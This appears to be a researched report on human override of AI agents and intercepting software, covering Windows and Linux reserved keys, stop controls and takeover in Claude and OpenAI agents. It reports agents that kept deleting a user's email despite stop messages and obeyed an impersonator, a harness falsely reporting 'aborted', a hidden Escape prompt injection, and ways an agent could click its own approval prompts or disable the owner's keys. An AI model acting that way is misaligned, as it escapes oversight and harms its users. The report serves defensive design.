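# Human override of AI systems that sit between the user and the operating system

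## Where the layer sits and what taking back control requires

In a human override, a person takes back control from an automated system that is already running. This has become a practical question on ordinary computers because more and more software sits between people and the operating system, the program (such as Windows, macOS, Linux or Android) that manages files, screen and devices. Some of this software acts for the person. For example, a computer-use agent is an AI model that operates programs through screenshots, mouse movements and keystrokes. Other software checks actions attempted by a person or program and allows or refuses them. This report calls both kinds "intercepting layers", meaning software that issues actions itself or that actions must pass through before the operating system carries them out.

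Suppose a woman asks an agent on her computer to delete duplicate photographs from a folder. The agent moves the pointer and permanently deletes two files a second, and after a while she sees that it is deleting the originals too. She can grab the mouse to stop it, but the agent is using the mouse as well. She can also type "stop" into the chat window, press Escape, close the window, end the program or unplug the computer. Each of these acts on a different part of the system, and some of them won't stop the deletion. Which ones work depends first on where the layer sits between her and the operating system.

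### The places where software can intervene

The shallowest place for the layer is the stream of keystrokes and mouse movements. On Windows, a program can install a hook, a function that receives each event before the target program does and, according to Microsoft, can modify or discard it. Key-remapping tools and some parental filters work this way. A hook detects little beyond keyboard and mouse input, so it misses a script deleting a folder. It is also unreliable. A low-level keyboard hook has to respond within a time limit, which is at most one second on recent versions of Windows. According to Microsoft's *LowLevelKeyboardProc callback function*, Windows silently removes a hook that misses the limit, which lets later keystrokes through unfiltered, and the program that installed the hook has no way to find out.

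Software can also write into the same stream. Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010) describes the Windows function for this, SendInput, as a back door into the mechanism that the keyboard and mouse drivers use. An agent's click therefore arrives by the same route as the person's. For Windows CE, an older system for small devices, Microsoft says that no other input comes between the events of one batch, so a person who clicks Cancel during a batch has to wait for it to finish.

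Since Vista, Windows has run programs at different privilege levels and allowed synthetic input only into programs at the same level or a lower one. Microsoft's *What is User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) on Vista* describes the same limit for messages between windows, unless the more privileged program explicitly allows them. An ordinary agent's synthetic clicks therefore can't reach a stop button in a more privileged window. When this rule blocks a click, neither the return value nor the error code identifies it as the cause, so the agent, or a person reading its log, has to guess why the click failed.

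Accessibility services, which exist to support screen readers and similar aids, go a step deeper. They give a program a structured list of what is on the screen, such as a button labelled Delete, and a way to press it. An agent using them can delete a file without moving the pointer, so a person watching the pointer would see nothing until the file was gone. On Android, such a service can also filter key presses before other apps receive them, if the user permits it. These services can't reach work that happens without a window.

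A background process that holds the user's credentials can act without using the screen. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) traced how such agents run, using OpenClaw as their model. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install themselves and connect to their mail, calendar and files. It runs in an endless loop, waiting for an event such as a chat message, a timer or a call from a web service. A gateway checks who may send these events. The program then assembles memory, chat history and tool descriptions into a prompt and sends it to a language model. If the reply requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result and calls the model again, until the task is done or it reaches a step limit. It also keeps a queue of pending tasks. Closing the chat window doesn't stop the agent, because the window is only one of its channels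 and the next timer can start a new round. When the agent deletes an email, the deletion takes place on the mail provider's server, so the user's own operating system handles only a network connection and has no file to protect.

The lowest place the layer can sit is in a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs with full rights over the machine. Security products put drivers there because requests to open files, start programs and make network connections all pass through the kernel, and a driver can refuse any of them, whichever user or program made the request. Ordinary programs cannot bypass the driver. But nothing below the kernel catches a fault, so a driver that crashes can crash the whole computer, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

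### Acting for the user, or vetting the user

What override means depends on the layer's job. An acting layer, such as the photograph agent, carries out work for the user. A vetting layer, such as a security driver or a login filter, examines actions and allows or refuses them. If the agent crashes halfway, it leaves the folder in a mess but the keyboard still works, whereas a crashed login filter may leave the owner unable to do anything. Engineers call a layer fail-open if actions pass unchecked when it breaks down, as with the keyboard hook, and fail-closed if its breakdown blocks them all. An easy off switch for a vetting layer is also a security risk, because someone who stole the laptop could use it.

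*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness, the program around a language model that turns the model's replies into actions. The harness both runs the tools that the model requests and decides which commands need the person's approval first. *CrabOS* (Yang and Ma, 2026) puts the vetting of commands into the operating system itself. Every call, from a person or an AI, goes through one audited entry point with five stages, one of which suspends a sensitive operation until the user confirms it. CrabOS is a research system with a few case studies, so it provides evidence that such a gate can be built but little evidence of how people would respond to using it every day.

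### Five ways to take control back

A pause suspends the work so that it can resume from the same point. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) formally defines a pause as the runtime saving the state of execution at a checkpoint and resuming from there once a stated condition holds. The definition also permits a timeout, after which the work resumes anyway. A timeout suits an automatic check, but it is a hazard for someone who has paused an agent to read what it did, because the agent may resume before they have finished.

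A stop ends the layer's current activity. Under Joshi's requirements, no tool starts and no request goes to the model after the harness has accepted the stop. Open approval prompts close, because a late click on Allow could otherwise run the step. Helper agents also stop, and the model later receives an accurate account of what ran. Joshi built a harness called Crewroom and checked it against these requirements. In the mode that runs a single task without a window, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately returned "aborted before completion", but the command kept running for about half a minute and finished its work in all three runs. The false message seems worse than the delay. Only one harness was tested, and by its builder, but the conditions were ordinary.

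In a takeover, the person works directly on the same screen or task while the layer waits. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed the interfaces of 22 agent systems and treated interruption and takeover as two parts of one design pattern. They point out that handover is difficult when an action is unfinished. The system may abort the action or finish the current step, and it may have to roll back changes afterwards.

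A bypass is a route to the operating system that does not pass through the layer, such as a recovery mode that starts the computer without the faulty driver. Organisations often prepare one as break-glass access, an emergency credential or procedure that skips the normal checks and leaves a record of its use.

Undo reverses what the layer has already done, and it is the least dependable of the five because so much of it depends on other people. According to Perez (2026) in *The Law of Stop*, a legal scholar's study of how to halt AI systems, no halt reverses messages already sent, orders and payments placed, or records changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nonetheless counts reversal as part of interruptibility, the property that people can safely pause, redirect or stop a system, and that the system neither prevents this nor learns to avoid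 it. Mathematical models of that last condition exist. The Consensus assigns the duty to revert an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment in which it runs.

### How the command travels

An in-band command, such as the word "stop" typed into a chat, reaches the layer as ordinary input that it must interpret. An out-of-band command takes effect whatever the layer does, because something else executes it. For example, the operating system ends the process, or the mail provider revokes the password.

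A stop command sent in-band can arrive too late or fail to stop the agent. Joshi describes three ways a harness can handle a message that arrives during work: hold it for the next turn, insert it into the running turn at the next step, or refuse it while the turn is closing. If the harness holds the message, "stop" reaches the model only after the work is over. Even a message that arrives in time is only text among other text. Pirch and colleagues make this point about the safety instructions in an agent's configuration files, which work only through the model, so later input can override them. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent kept deleting its owner's email while she sent it messages to stop. An agent can also obey the wrong person. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed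 his display name to match the owner's.

For reasons like these, the *Singapore Consensus* recommends that developers build shutdown and override outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system. Perez explains that this can work because a model only produces output, and a conventional program turns that output into action. That program halts when someone revokes its credential, closes its account or cuts its connection, no matter what the model produces.

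The command still has to reach the right part of the system. Perez identifies six places where an agent can be halted: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Instructions the model has already issued may still run after it is halted. If one tool is cut off, the program may try another, and if the program's server is shut down, someone can start the program again elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy the logs and does not recall messages already sent. The woman with the photographs can shut her laptop, which helps if the agent runs on it. If the agent runs on a rented server and the photographs are in cloud storage, the agent can continue, and she can no longer see what it is doing.

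Finally, the user has to know that her command goes where it seems to go. Any program can draw a fake stop button on the screen or cover up a real one. A trusted path prevents this by giving the user a channel to the operating system that no ordinary program can imitate or block. The best-known example is Ctrl+Alt+Del on Windows.

### What the person can see

Opacity means that a person cannot see what the layer is doing, what it has done, or why. Settings alone can hide current activity. Pirch and colleagues found that in OpenClaw-type agents, the part of the transcript users see depends on the gateway, the channel and the chosen level of detail. Past effects are opaque when the record is wrong, as with Crewroom's "aborted". Joshi's remedy after a crash is a blunt notice that the outcome is unknown and should be checked before the action is repeated.

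Showing an agent's reasons is harder. Many agents display their reasoning step by step, and Feng and colleagues consider this valuable for catching unsafe behaviour, provided the displayed reasoning is faithful to the process that produced the action. They also warn that too much detail overwhelms people. A person who sees the originals disappearing doesn't need reasons to stop the agent, but needs them more when deciding whether to let it carry on.

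### How many actions get through

A short formula puts these pieces together:

N = r × (t_notice + t_decide + t_send + t_halt) + q

N is the number of actions that complete before control returns, counted from the first wrong one, and r is the rate in actions per second. The four delays, in seconds, are the times the person takes to notice, to decide and to send the command, and the time the layer takes to halt. The last term, q, is the number of queued actions that still run afterwards.

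Suppose the agent deletes r = 2 photographs a second. She needs 8 seconds to notice, 4 to decide and 3 to send the command. The agent halts 1 second later, with q = 5 deletions still in the queue, so she loses 2 × 16 + 5 = 37 photographs. Different remedies change different terms, and the table changes one term at a time, using values that are also invented.

| Term | Remedy | Change | Photographs lost |
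|---|---|---|---|
| t_notice | live list of actions, alert on bulk deletion | 8 s to 2 s | 25 |
| t_decide | a pause that costs little to reverse | 4 s to 1 s | 31 |
| t_send | one dedicated key in place of a typed message | 3 s to 0.5 s | 32 |
| t_halt | a check before every action | 1 s to 0.5 s | 36 |
| q | a stop that also empties the queue | 5 to 0 | 32 |
| r | a speed limit on deletions | 2 to 1 per second | 21 |

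The better stop key, which is what most people would think of first, saves five photographs here. Noticing sooner saves twelve.

Deciding can take far longer than four seconds. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) observes that people avoid an emergency stop when the restart is slow and costly, and prefer to let the process run. It proposes a limited intervention instead, with the same control used to resume. People also fail to intervene for other reasons. Perez describes an accident at a Boston-area station in February 2026, when riders walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked button beside them. Trained people hesitate too. Pilots are supposed to break off unstable landing approaches, but by the figures Perez cites, they do so only about 3% of the time.

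The halting time can also mislead, because the screen may show that the agent has halted when it has not. If the photograph agent behaved as Crewroom did and its deletion script ran for 30 seconds after the stop, the loss would be 2 × 45 + 5 = 95 files. The rate r should count files rather than commands, because one command can empty an entire folder. When that happens, no human can react fast enough to prevent the loss.

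A hold differs from all of these in that it can postpone the damage until after control returns, without shortening any delay. Suppose the system delays every irreversible action by 30 seconds. The agent halts at second 16, and the queued deletions have entered the hold by about second 19. The first deletion would become final at second 30. All 37 photographs survive if the stop also empties the hold; otherwise they are deleted one after another from second 30 on, even though the agent has halted. If she had been making coffee and noticed after 40 seconds, the agent would have halted at second 48, and the 36 deletions from the first 18 seconds would already be final. A hold also doesn't suit every action. Deletions and outgoing mail can usually wait half a minute, but a stock trade may not be worth making by then.

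### Four questions for any case

1. Does the command arrive? The person needs a working device and a channel that the layer has not seized, delayed or locked.
2. Does it bind the layer? A command binds when the layer cannot reinterpret it, put it off or carry on by another route. With a vetting layer, the test is whether the bypass really avoids it.
3. Does the person know when to give it? This depends on what she can see, and on whether she feels entitled to act before she is sure.
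4. What remains to be repaired afterwards? Someone has to find out what completed, reverse what is reversible, and settle who does that work on systems that the person does not control.

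## Keys reserved by the operating system

Making sure a person's command reaches the operating system was a problem well before AI agents. Suppose someone leaves a shared computer running a program that fills the screen with a copy of the login prompt. The next user types her password into it, because the program draws everything she sees and receives everything she types. An agent that controls the mouse can put its owner in a similar position, even if it isn't malicious.

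In the 1980s the US Defense Department published criteria for rating the security of computer systems. To earn the rating B2, one of the stricter classes, a system needed a trusted path between the user and its trusted computing base, the part that enforces the security rules. The system had to use this path for login, and only the user could open it. If programs could open it too, people would get used to typing a password whenever an official-looking screen appeared. For class B3, the path also had to be available for other sensitive steps, such as changing a session's security level, and had to be impossible to mistake for any other channel.

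The criteria also required testers to check that no unauthorised program could make the trusted computing base stop responding to other users, a condition that any stop key also depends on.

### What happens after Ctrl+Alt+Del

Microsoft needed a key combination for Windows NT 3.1 that no application could intercept. *Why is Control-Alt-Delete the secure attention sequence (SAS)?* (2005), a blog post by a Microsoft engineer, recounts how the security architect Jim Kelly found that Ctrl+Alt+Del was the only combination no program on the market already used, because it rebooted the computer. A reader commented under the post that any combination would have been equally secure, so long as Windows trapped it before anything outside the trusted computing base could handle it.

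Winlogon, the Windows component that manages sign-in, traps Ctrl+Alt+Del. According to Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon*, it registers the key combination while the computer starts, before any other program can hook it. Winlogon then creates three desktops, which are separate sets of windows that share one screen, keyboard and mouse. One is for the user's programs, one for the screen saver and one for Winlogon itself. When someone presses Ctrl+Alt+Del, Winlogon switches the display to its own desktop. The user's programs keep running, but their windows stay on the user's desktop and cannot draw over Winlogon's.

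A program with a keyboard hook can still block most other keys, including Escape, which some desktop agents use as their stop key. Parts of Microsoft's description are old, but Windows 11 still has the separate desktop. The old parts refer to GINA, a replaceable sign-in module that Windows Vista ignores, according to Microsoft's *Interaction Between Winlogon and GINA*.

On current versions, the user sees a plain full-screen menu where she can lock the computer, sign out, or open Task Manager, which lists the running programs and can end them. Task Manager opens on the ordinary desktop, so the protected screen protects only her choice from the menu.

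The method also depends on the user knowing that she should have to press the keys first. In another comment under the 2005 post, a reader objects that most people will type a password into any box that looks right without asking why they didn't have to press them. Administrators can also make the key press at sign-in optional. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* says that the company added this option for people with physical impairments that make the keys hard to press together, and that it leaves them more exposed to programs that intercept passwords.

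### A program that takes the keyboard and mouse

Microsoft's *BlockInput* describes a function that keeps keyboard and mouse events from reaching applications. The function has a legitimate use in scripts, where a nudge of the mouse can send an automated click to the wrong place. The manual for AutoHotkey, a Windows tool for scripting keystrokes, gives an example that blocks the user's input, sends its own keystrokes and clicks, and then lifts the block.

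Suppose the photograph agent does the same and then starts deleting originals before it lifts the block. The owner's key presses no longer change even Windows' record of which keys are down. Only the thread that set the block (a thread is one strand of a program's execution) can still send synthetic input. Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* explains that the function inserts no events and returns zero when another thread has already blocked input. A helper program therefore could not click Stop for her. It could not lift the block either, because only the thread that set the block can do that.

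According to Microsoft, Windows itself restores blocked input if the blocking thread exits unexpectedly, the system displays a hard error message, or the user presses Ctrl+Alt+Del. The user controls only the key press, which works without any action by the agent.

Pressing Ctrl+Alt+Del does not end the agent, however. If the deletions run as a script rather than as clicks, they continue while she reads the menu. The earlier example assumed 2 deletions a second, 8 seconds to notice and 4 to decide. Suppose she then spends 10 seconds trying the unresponsive mouse and the Escape key, 1 second on Ctrl+Alt+Del, and 12 seconds finding the agent in Task Manager and ending it. She loses 2 × (8 + 4 + 11 + 12) = 70 photographs, assuming that ending the program also stops the queued deletions. If she had signed out instead, and that had ended the agent within 3 seconds, she would have lost 52. Most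 of those 52 would have been deleted before she pressed the right keys, so knowing the keys in advance would save more photographs than a faster menu.

### The secure desktop and the privilege rule

Windows also uses a protected desktop, called the secure desktop, for permission prompts. When a program requests administrator rights, User Account Control asks the user to approve, by default on that desktop. Only trusted processes running under the operating system's own account may run there, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control*. The same document describes two attacks that this prevents. A program can draw a false prompt to collect a password, or it can hide the real mouse pointer and display a false one some distance away, so that a user who thinks she is clicking elsewhere actually clicks Allow.

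Administrators can turn off the secure desktop, and prompts then appear among the user's other windows. The February 2026 version of the US Defense Department's security guide for Windows 11 still requires the secure desktop when administrators give consent (STIG Viewer, *User Account Control must prompt administrators for consent on the secure desktop*, 2026).

A second defence is User Interface Privilege Isolation, the rule that keeps synthetic clicks out of more privileged windows. It also stops a program from installing hooks in a more privileged one, so an agent could not intercept the input of a stop control that ran at a higher level. The rule does not apply between programs at the same level, which leaves a weakness in the approval prompts that agent developers build themselves. If the prompt is an ordinary window at the agent's own level, an agent that operates the whole screen could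 in principle click Allow on its own request. Windows does not prevent this, so the agent's developer has to do so by other means.

The rule has an exception for accessibility programs, which must be able to operate every window for users who cannot do so themselves. Windows calls this privilege UIAccess. According to a companion page in Microsoft's *User Account Control* series, a program needs a verifiable digital signature to get it and must sit in a folder that only administrators can change. Microsoft's *Why is it so hard to write a program that requires UI* (2012) explains that these conditions exist because the privilege lets a program with low rights operate the windows of one with high rights, which makes it a valuable target. An AI agent with UIAccess could do the same, so anyone who installs an agent should check whether it has this privilege.

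The companion page also says that if a permission prompt appears during a remote assistance session, the helper's session pauses while the user answers it on the secure desktop. A computer-use agent that works through screenshots and clicks is in much the same position as the helper, so the prompt should pause it too. A setting can move the prompts to the ordinary desktop, where the helper can answer them. Microsoft leaves this setting off by default and warns that turning it on makes it easier for a malicious program to intercept what passes between the user and the prompt.

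### The Linux keys

Morton (2001), in *Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling*, describes a more drastic protection against false login screens on Linux. An administrator first has to assign a key combination, and Morton suggests Ctrl+Alt+Pause. When the user presses it, the kernel kills every program that could be showing a false login screen, which means every program that has the console (the machine's own screen and keyboard) open. This includes the X server, which draws the graphical desktop. On a machine set to start with a graphical login, the X server then restarts, and the user can trust the login screen it brings up.

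Morton admits that the key also kills programs that nobody wants killed. Some background programs, including a mouse driver and a version of cron (which runs scheduled tasks), hold the console open by mistake. One widely used Linux distribution started all its background services in a way that exposed them to the key. As a workaround, Morton suggested deleting three lines from the start-up scripts, but warned that system management programs might then malfunction.

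The "magic SysRq" keys cover more situations. The user holds Alt and SysRq (usually the Print Screen key) and presses a letter. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Magic System Request Key Hacks*, the kernel responds to these keys whatever else it is doing, unless it has locked up completely.

| Letter | What the kernel does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| K | kills all programs on the current console | programs elsewhere on the machine |
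| E | sends every process except the first a request to terminate | processes that ignore the request |
| I | kills every process except the first | the first process, which can start others |
| S | tries to write pending file data to disk | all running programs |
| U | tries to make the disks read-only | programs, which can no longer save there |
| B | reboots at once, without saving | whatever starts automatically |
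| O | switches the machine off, if it supports this | nothing running |

On Linux, SysRq-E is an in-band command because it relies on each process to exit when signalled, while SysRq-I is out-of-band because the kernel kills the processes without their cooperation. SysRq-I is therefore the safer choice for a runaway agent that keeps starting helpers, though the user loses any unsaved work. The agent may still return if someone has set it up as a service that restarts automatically.

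U is less drastic and may suit the photograph case better. It makes disks read-only, so a script cannot delete files from them. But the change takes effect only when the kernel prints "OK" and "Done", and it does not protect photographs in cloud storage.

The documentation describes other limits. Some keyboards have no SysRq key, and some cannot register all the required keys at once. A setting determines which functions the keyboard can trigger, and a value of 0 disables them all. This setting does not restrict an administrator's program, which can trigger any function by writing a letter to a special file. An agent with administrator rights could therefore disable the keys for its owner and still trigger the functions itself.

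Both Linux documents also warn that K is not a "true" secure attention key of the kind found in systems rated C2. Morton adds that he does not know why, and the Defense Department's criteria actually list the trusted path under B2, a stricter class. Lennart Poettering, who leads the development of systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, describes a more practical weakness. After the kernel's key kills a user's programs, others can immediately reopen the console and carry on. The key can even kill the first process if it is writing to the console at that moment, which brings down the whole system.

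Version 257 of systemd, announced in *systemd 257 released* (2024), added an alternative closer to the Windows design. A systemd component watches the input devices for Ctrl+Alt+Shift+Esc, whichever session is on the screen, and sends a signal when it detects the combination. The login manager can respond by returning to the login screen, without having to kill any programs. The combination only works if the login manager supports it. According to the encyclopedia article *Secure attention key*, GNOME's login manager has supported it since version 47.

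### Software that presses the reserved keys

Under the criteria of the 1980s, only the user could open the trusted path. Windows makes documented exceptions. Microsoft's *SendSAS function (sas.h)* describes a function that simulates Ctrl+Alt+Del. Someone who cannot press three keys together needs an accessibility program to do this. If the computer's policy allows it, a background service may call the function, and so may a signed program with UIAccess in a protected folder. If nobody has configured the policy, only accessibility programs already running on the secure desktop may simulate the keys, according to a copy of Microsoft's policy text in *Disable or enable software Secure Attention Sequence*.

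The exception does limited damage, because a program that simulates the keys brings up the genuine Winlogon screen but does not gain the ability to operate it. However, the screen's appearance no longer shows that a person asked for it.

Owners of dedicated devices, however, may not want customers to reach the menu, so Microsoft offers an optional feature that suppresses key combinations. Microsoft's *Keyboard Filter* mentions that Ctrl+Alt+Delete may be unwelcome on such a device because customers can use it to lock the screen or close the running application. Someone using an AI system on a ticket machine or a shop terminal may have no reserved key because the owner has disabled it.

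Virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, make it even less certain that a person pressed the reserved keys, because software that controls a virtual machine from outside can send those keys as easily as any others. Ctrl+Alt+Del on a physical keyboard normally goes to the physical computer, so the program that displays the virtual machine has to send it reserved keys another way, such as through a menu. *Add Ctrl+Alt+Shift+Esc key command for logind's SecureAttentionKey* (n3rdopolis, 2025), a patch, added the new Linux combination to one such menu.

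### What the keys can and cannot do to an AI agent

When an agent works on the owner's screen, the reserved keys are a strong way to ensure that the owner's command gets through. They return control of the keyboard and mouse to the owner and show a screen that the agent cannot fake or click. They do much less to constrain the agent itself. Locking the screen leaves programs running. Ending a program works only if the owner can identify it, which is hard when the agent runs under the name of a general-purpose tool or as a service with no window.

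Pressing Ctrl+Alt+Del does not stop an agent running on a rented server, and neither does shutting the laptop. The Winlogon menu offers no way to end the program on the server or revoke the agent's mail password. No reserved key can restore a deleted photograph or recall a message. Designers reserved these keys to protect passwords from fake login screens, which only required establishing which program the user was using.

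If the keys fail, the owner can still use the power button. A short press only signals the operating system, which may respond by putting the computer to sleep. Holding the button for several seconds cuts the power on most computers, whatever the software is doing. Data not yet written to the disk is lost, as with SysRq+B, which the kernel documentation compares to the reset button.

A restart can also confirm which operating system is running, which no key combination can do. The Microsoft engineer conceded in the comments that someone who does not know has to reboot to be sure that it is Windows NT. However, an agent that launches at start-up may resume its task after the restart. It is safer to disconnect the machine from the network first, or start it in a reduced mode such as Safe Mode, and to revoke the agent's passwords from another device.

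## Stop and takeover controls in desktop agents

The reserved keys return a person to a screen she can trust, but they are a crude way to correct an agent that is doing a useful job slightly wrong, so she depends on the controls the agent's maker provides for that. In late 2026, makers offered three main arrangements: the agent could share the person's desktop, work in a browser on a computer the maker runs, or use a second desktop on the person's computer.

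Suppose the woman with the photographs also has 60 scanned letters, and asks an agent to sort them into folders for tax, insurance and health. Partway through, she notices insurance letters in the tax folder. She wants to stop the agent, move the misfiled letters herself and then let it finish.

### A desktop shared with the agent

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can operate the user's own screen. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes the version that people start from a terminal, a window for typed commands. In October 2026, this version was still a research preview for Macs. The program takes a screenshot, shrinks it and sends it to the model. The model replies with an action, such as a click, and the program carries it out and takes the next screenshot. A screenshot of a laptop screen 3,456 pixels wide shrinks to about 1,372 pixels, so the model may be unable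 to read a small warning that the user can read.

Before Claude uses an app for the first time in a session, the program shows a prompt in the terminal, where the user can allow the app for that session or refuse it. For the Finder, the Mac's file manager, the prompt warns that the app can read or write any file. A user who wants Claude to sort letters there has to approve that access before seeing it move any of them. Even after approval, Claude can only view browsers and trading platforms, and in terminals it can click but not type.

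Anthropic leaves the terminal, where the permission prompt appears, out of the screenshots the model receives. This would make it harder for the model to click Allow on its own request.

The program also lets only one Claude session control the screen at a time, so two sessions can't move the mouse at once. A session locks the screen with its first screen action and keeps the lock until it exits, even if its task finished long ago. If the woman stops the agent and opens a new session to fix what went wrong, the new session can't use the screen until she exits the one holding the lock, which the error message names.

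Each time Claude starts using the screen in a new turn, the user gets a notification that pressing Escape will stop it. The key works from any window and aborts the current action immediately. Ctrl+C in the terminal also works. Anthropic's program intercepts the keypress, so the command does not go through the model as a stop message in chat would. But unlike Ctrl+Alt+Del, Escape is not reserved by the operating system, so it works only while Anthropic's program is running and receives it.

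The program consumes the Escape key press, so no other app receives it. In most apps, Escape closes the dialog in front. Suppose a security warning is open while Claude reads a web page in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to press Escape, an attack called prompt injection. If the app received the key press, Claude could dismiss the warning for the attacker. Because the program consumes it, the warning stays open, and the attacker can at most stop the agent. This also prevents the user from accidentally closing a dialog she still needs when she presses Escape herself.

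Suppose Claude is moving the letters in the Finder, one every 10 seconds, and she needs 8 seconds to notice the first mistake, 4 to decide to stop it and half a second to press Escape. By then, one or two letters are in the wrong folder. The program aborts the current action, brings back the apps it had hidden and returns control to her. Letters already moved stay where they are, so she drags the misfiled ones to the insurance folder and types a correction in the terminal. The session still holds the lock and her approvals, so Claude can continue without asking for access to the Finder again.

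However, Claude would probably not use the Finder for this job. Anthropic has it try more precise tools first, and an ordinary shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, can move files. A script of such commands can move 60 letters in under a second, so her only useful chance to intervene is before it runs. Anthropic's *Desktop application*, a guide to the part of Claude's desktop app that programmers use, describes settings that therefore matter more here than any stop key. In the Manual setting, the app asks before each command. In the Accept edits setting, it runs common file commands without asking, including the one that moves files.

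The same app gives her two ways to redirect slower work. The stop button interrupts immediately, while Claude reads a typed correction only after finishing its current action. A correction is convenient if Claude is halfway through one letter. If the current action is a script that reads and files all 60, the correction would come too late, so she would need the stop button.

Anthropic's guide to screen control does not explain what happens to a shell command running in the background when the user presses Escape. Caution is reasonable, because the command in Joshi's test ran for another half minute after its harness reported it aborted. The guide also doesn't describe a way to undo file moves, so it is safer to check the folders themselves before moving any files back.

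Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes a more recent change to Cowork, the part of the desktop app for longer office tasks. On macOS 15 or later, Claude works there in background windows by default. It does not take the pointer or keyboard, generally waits while the user is typing, and requests permission before it takes over the full screen. She can switch to "Full control" if she prefers the older behaviour. When Claude works in the background, it doesn't compete with her for the mouse, but she also can't follow what it is doing by watching the pointer. This probably increases the earlier formula's t_notice, the time she takes to notice a mistake.

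Anthropic acknowledges that no sandbox separates Claude from the user's apps. It trains Claude to avoid risky operations, including modifying or deleting files, but warns that this training is not absolute. App approvals also have a gap, because clicking a link in an approved email app may open Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

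### A browser on the maker's computer

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own remote browser. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the user could take over the browser at any point. OpenAI also trained Operator to hand control to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. In takeover mode, Operator did not collect or screenshot what the user entered.

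Before releasing Operator, OpenAI tested the model without safeguards on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users, and published the results in its *Operator System Card* (2025). The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, 8 of which were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other 5 included an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and two cases in which the model removed labels from emails in bulk. The emails that lost their labels still exist, but someone has to work out where each one belongs.

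OpenAI relied mainly on confirmations to limit such errors, and estimated that they cut the risk by about 90%. On 607 test tasks, the finished model requested confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. In the other 8%, no prompt would have given the user a chance to refuse.

Operator could also pause without a command from the user. On certain sites, such as email services, watch mode paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page, and she could resume the work when she came back. This addressed the problem of errors going unnoticed when nobody was watching the screen. However, watch mode could detect only absence, so the agent might well have kept working while a user had the page open but was thinking about something else.

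A separate monitor model looked for prompt injection on the screen and paused the task if it suspected any. In OpenAI's tests, it missed one of 77 attacks from the company's own trial sessions and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If false alarms were independent, a task with 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one needless pause. The detection rate depends on which attacks the testers already know. After one session turned up new attacks, OpenAI updated the monitor and raised the rate from 79% to 99% in a day.

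In July 2025, OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent and promised in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that users could interrupt, take over or stop at any point. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, an outside catalogue, also lists the ability to pause or stop at any time, but a listing doesn't show that the control works. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and replaced it with ChatGPT Work, which includes a remote browser.

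OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes how that browser worked in late 2026. ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the chat before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, and it asks the user to take over when it gets stuck. A user who wants to take over unprompted has to ask ChatGPT for a link to the browser. Her request is therefore in-band, meaning it goes through the model, whereas ChatGPT agent had a menu entry for taking over. On paper, the newer design gives a weaker guarantee that she can take over when the model is misbehaving. OpenAI's guide describes confirmations and sign-in at some length but doesn't mention watch mode.

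For the filing task, the letters would have to be in an online storage account, because the remote browser runs on another computer. She approves the site and signs in through a special form, which sends her password to the remote browser without showing it to the model. Then she closes her laptop and goes out. The agent keeps working and pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Moving a letter between folders is easy to reverse, so it may never trigger a confirmation, and every letter may already be in a folder when she checks her phone half an hour later.

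If some moves remain, she can stop the task, or request the link and correct the folders herself. Stopping does not recall a move that the agent has already sent to the storage service. OpenAI tells users to stop a task that goes wrong, but does not explain what happens to a click in progress. There is no general undo, so reversing the moves depends on what the storage service offers.

Independent accounts of takeover are few and mixed. The reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* could not get the signed-in browser to work in Safari on a Mac. In some attempts the agent requested a takeover, but the interface was frozen or the login panel did not appear. On an iPhone, the reviewer was able to take over, solve a CAPTCHA and hand control back to the agent, which then finished the job. The trial shows that a takeover button can be unusable when someone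 needs it, but it was one person's experience a day after OpenAI introduced sign-in, so it doesn't show how often takeover fails.

The display can also mislead the user about whether the work has stopped. A July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* listed two known problems. On iPhones, a task could appear paused after the user approved an action. The last screenshot could be blank even though the task had succeeded, so OpenAI advised checking the result before trying again.

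Stopping the task doesn't sign the agent out. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that, since sign-in arrived on 25 August 2026, the signed-in session stays on a computer at OpenAI until it expires or the user clears the browser's data. A user who has lost confidence in the agent therefore needs to clear the storage site's data in ChatGPT's settings as well as stop the task.

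How an agent resumes after a takeover is best documented for the withdrawn product. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. When she handed back control, it tried to continue from where it had stopped, but sometimes it had to set up the run again or prompt her again. The lack of screenshots protected her password, but it also meant that if she had moved five letters during the takeover, the agent had no pictures of her doing it. OpenAI's guide to the current browser explains how the browser protects passwords in the sign-in form, but not what it records during a manual takeover.

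OpenAI also offers agents that work on the user's own machine. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes plugins that let ChatGPT operate desktop apps or the user's regular Chrome browser, so the user and the agent again share a desktop. The letters could then stay on her computer.

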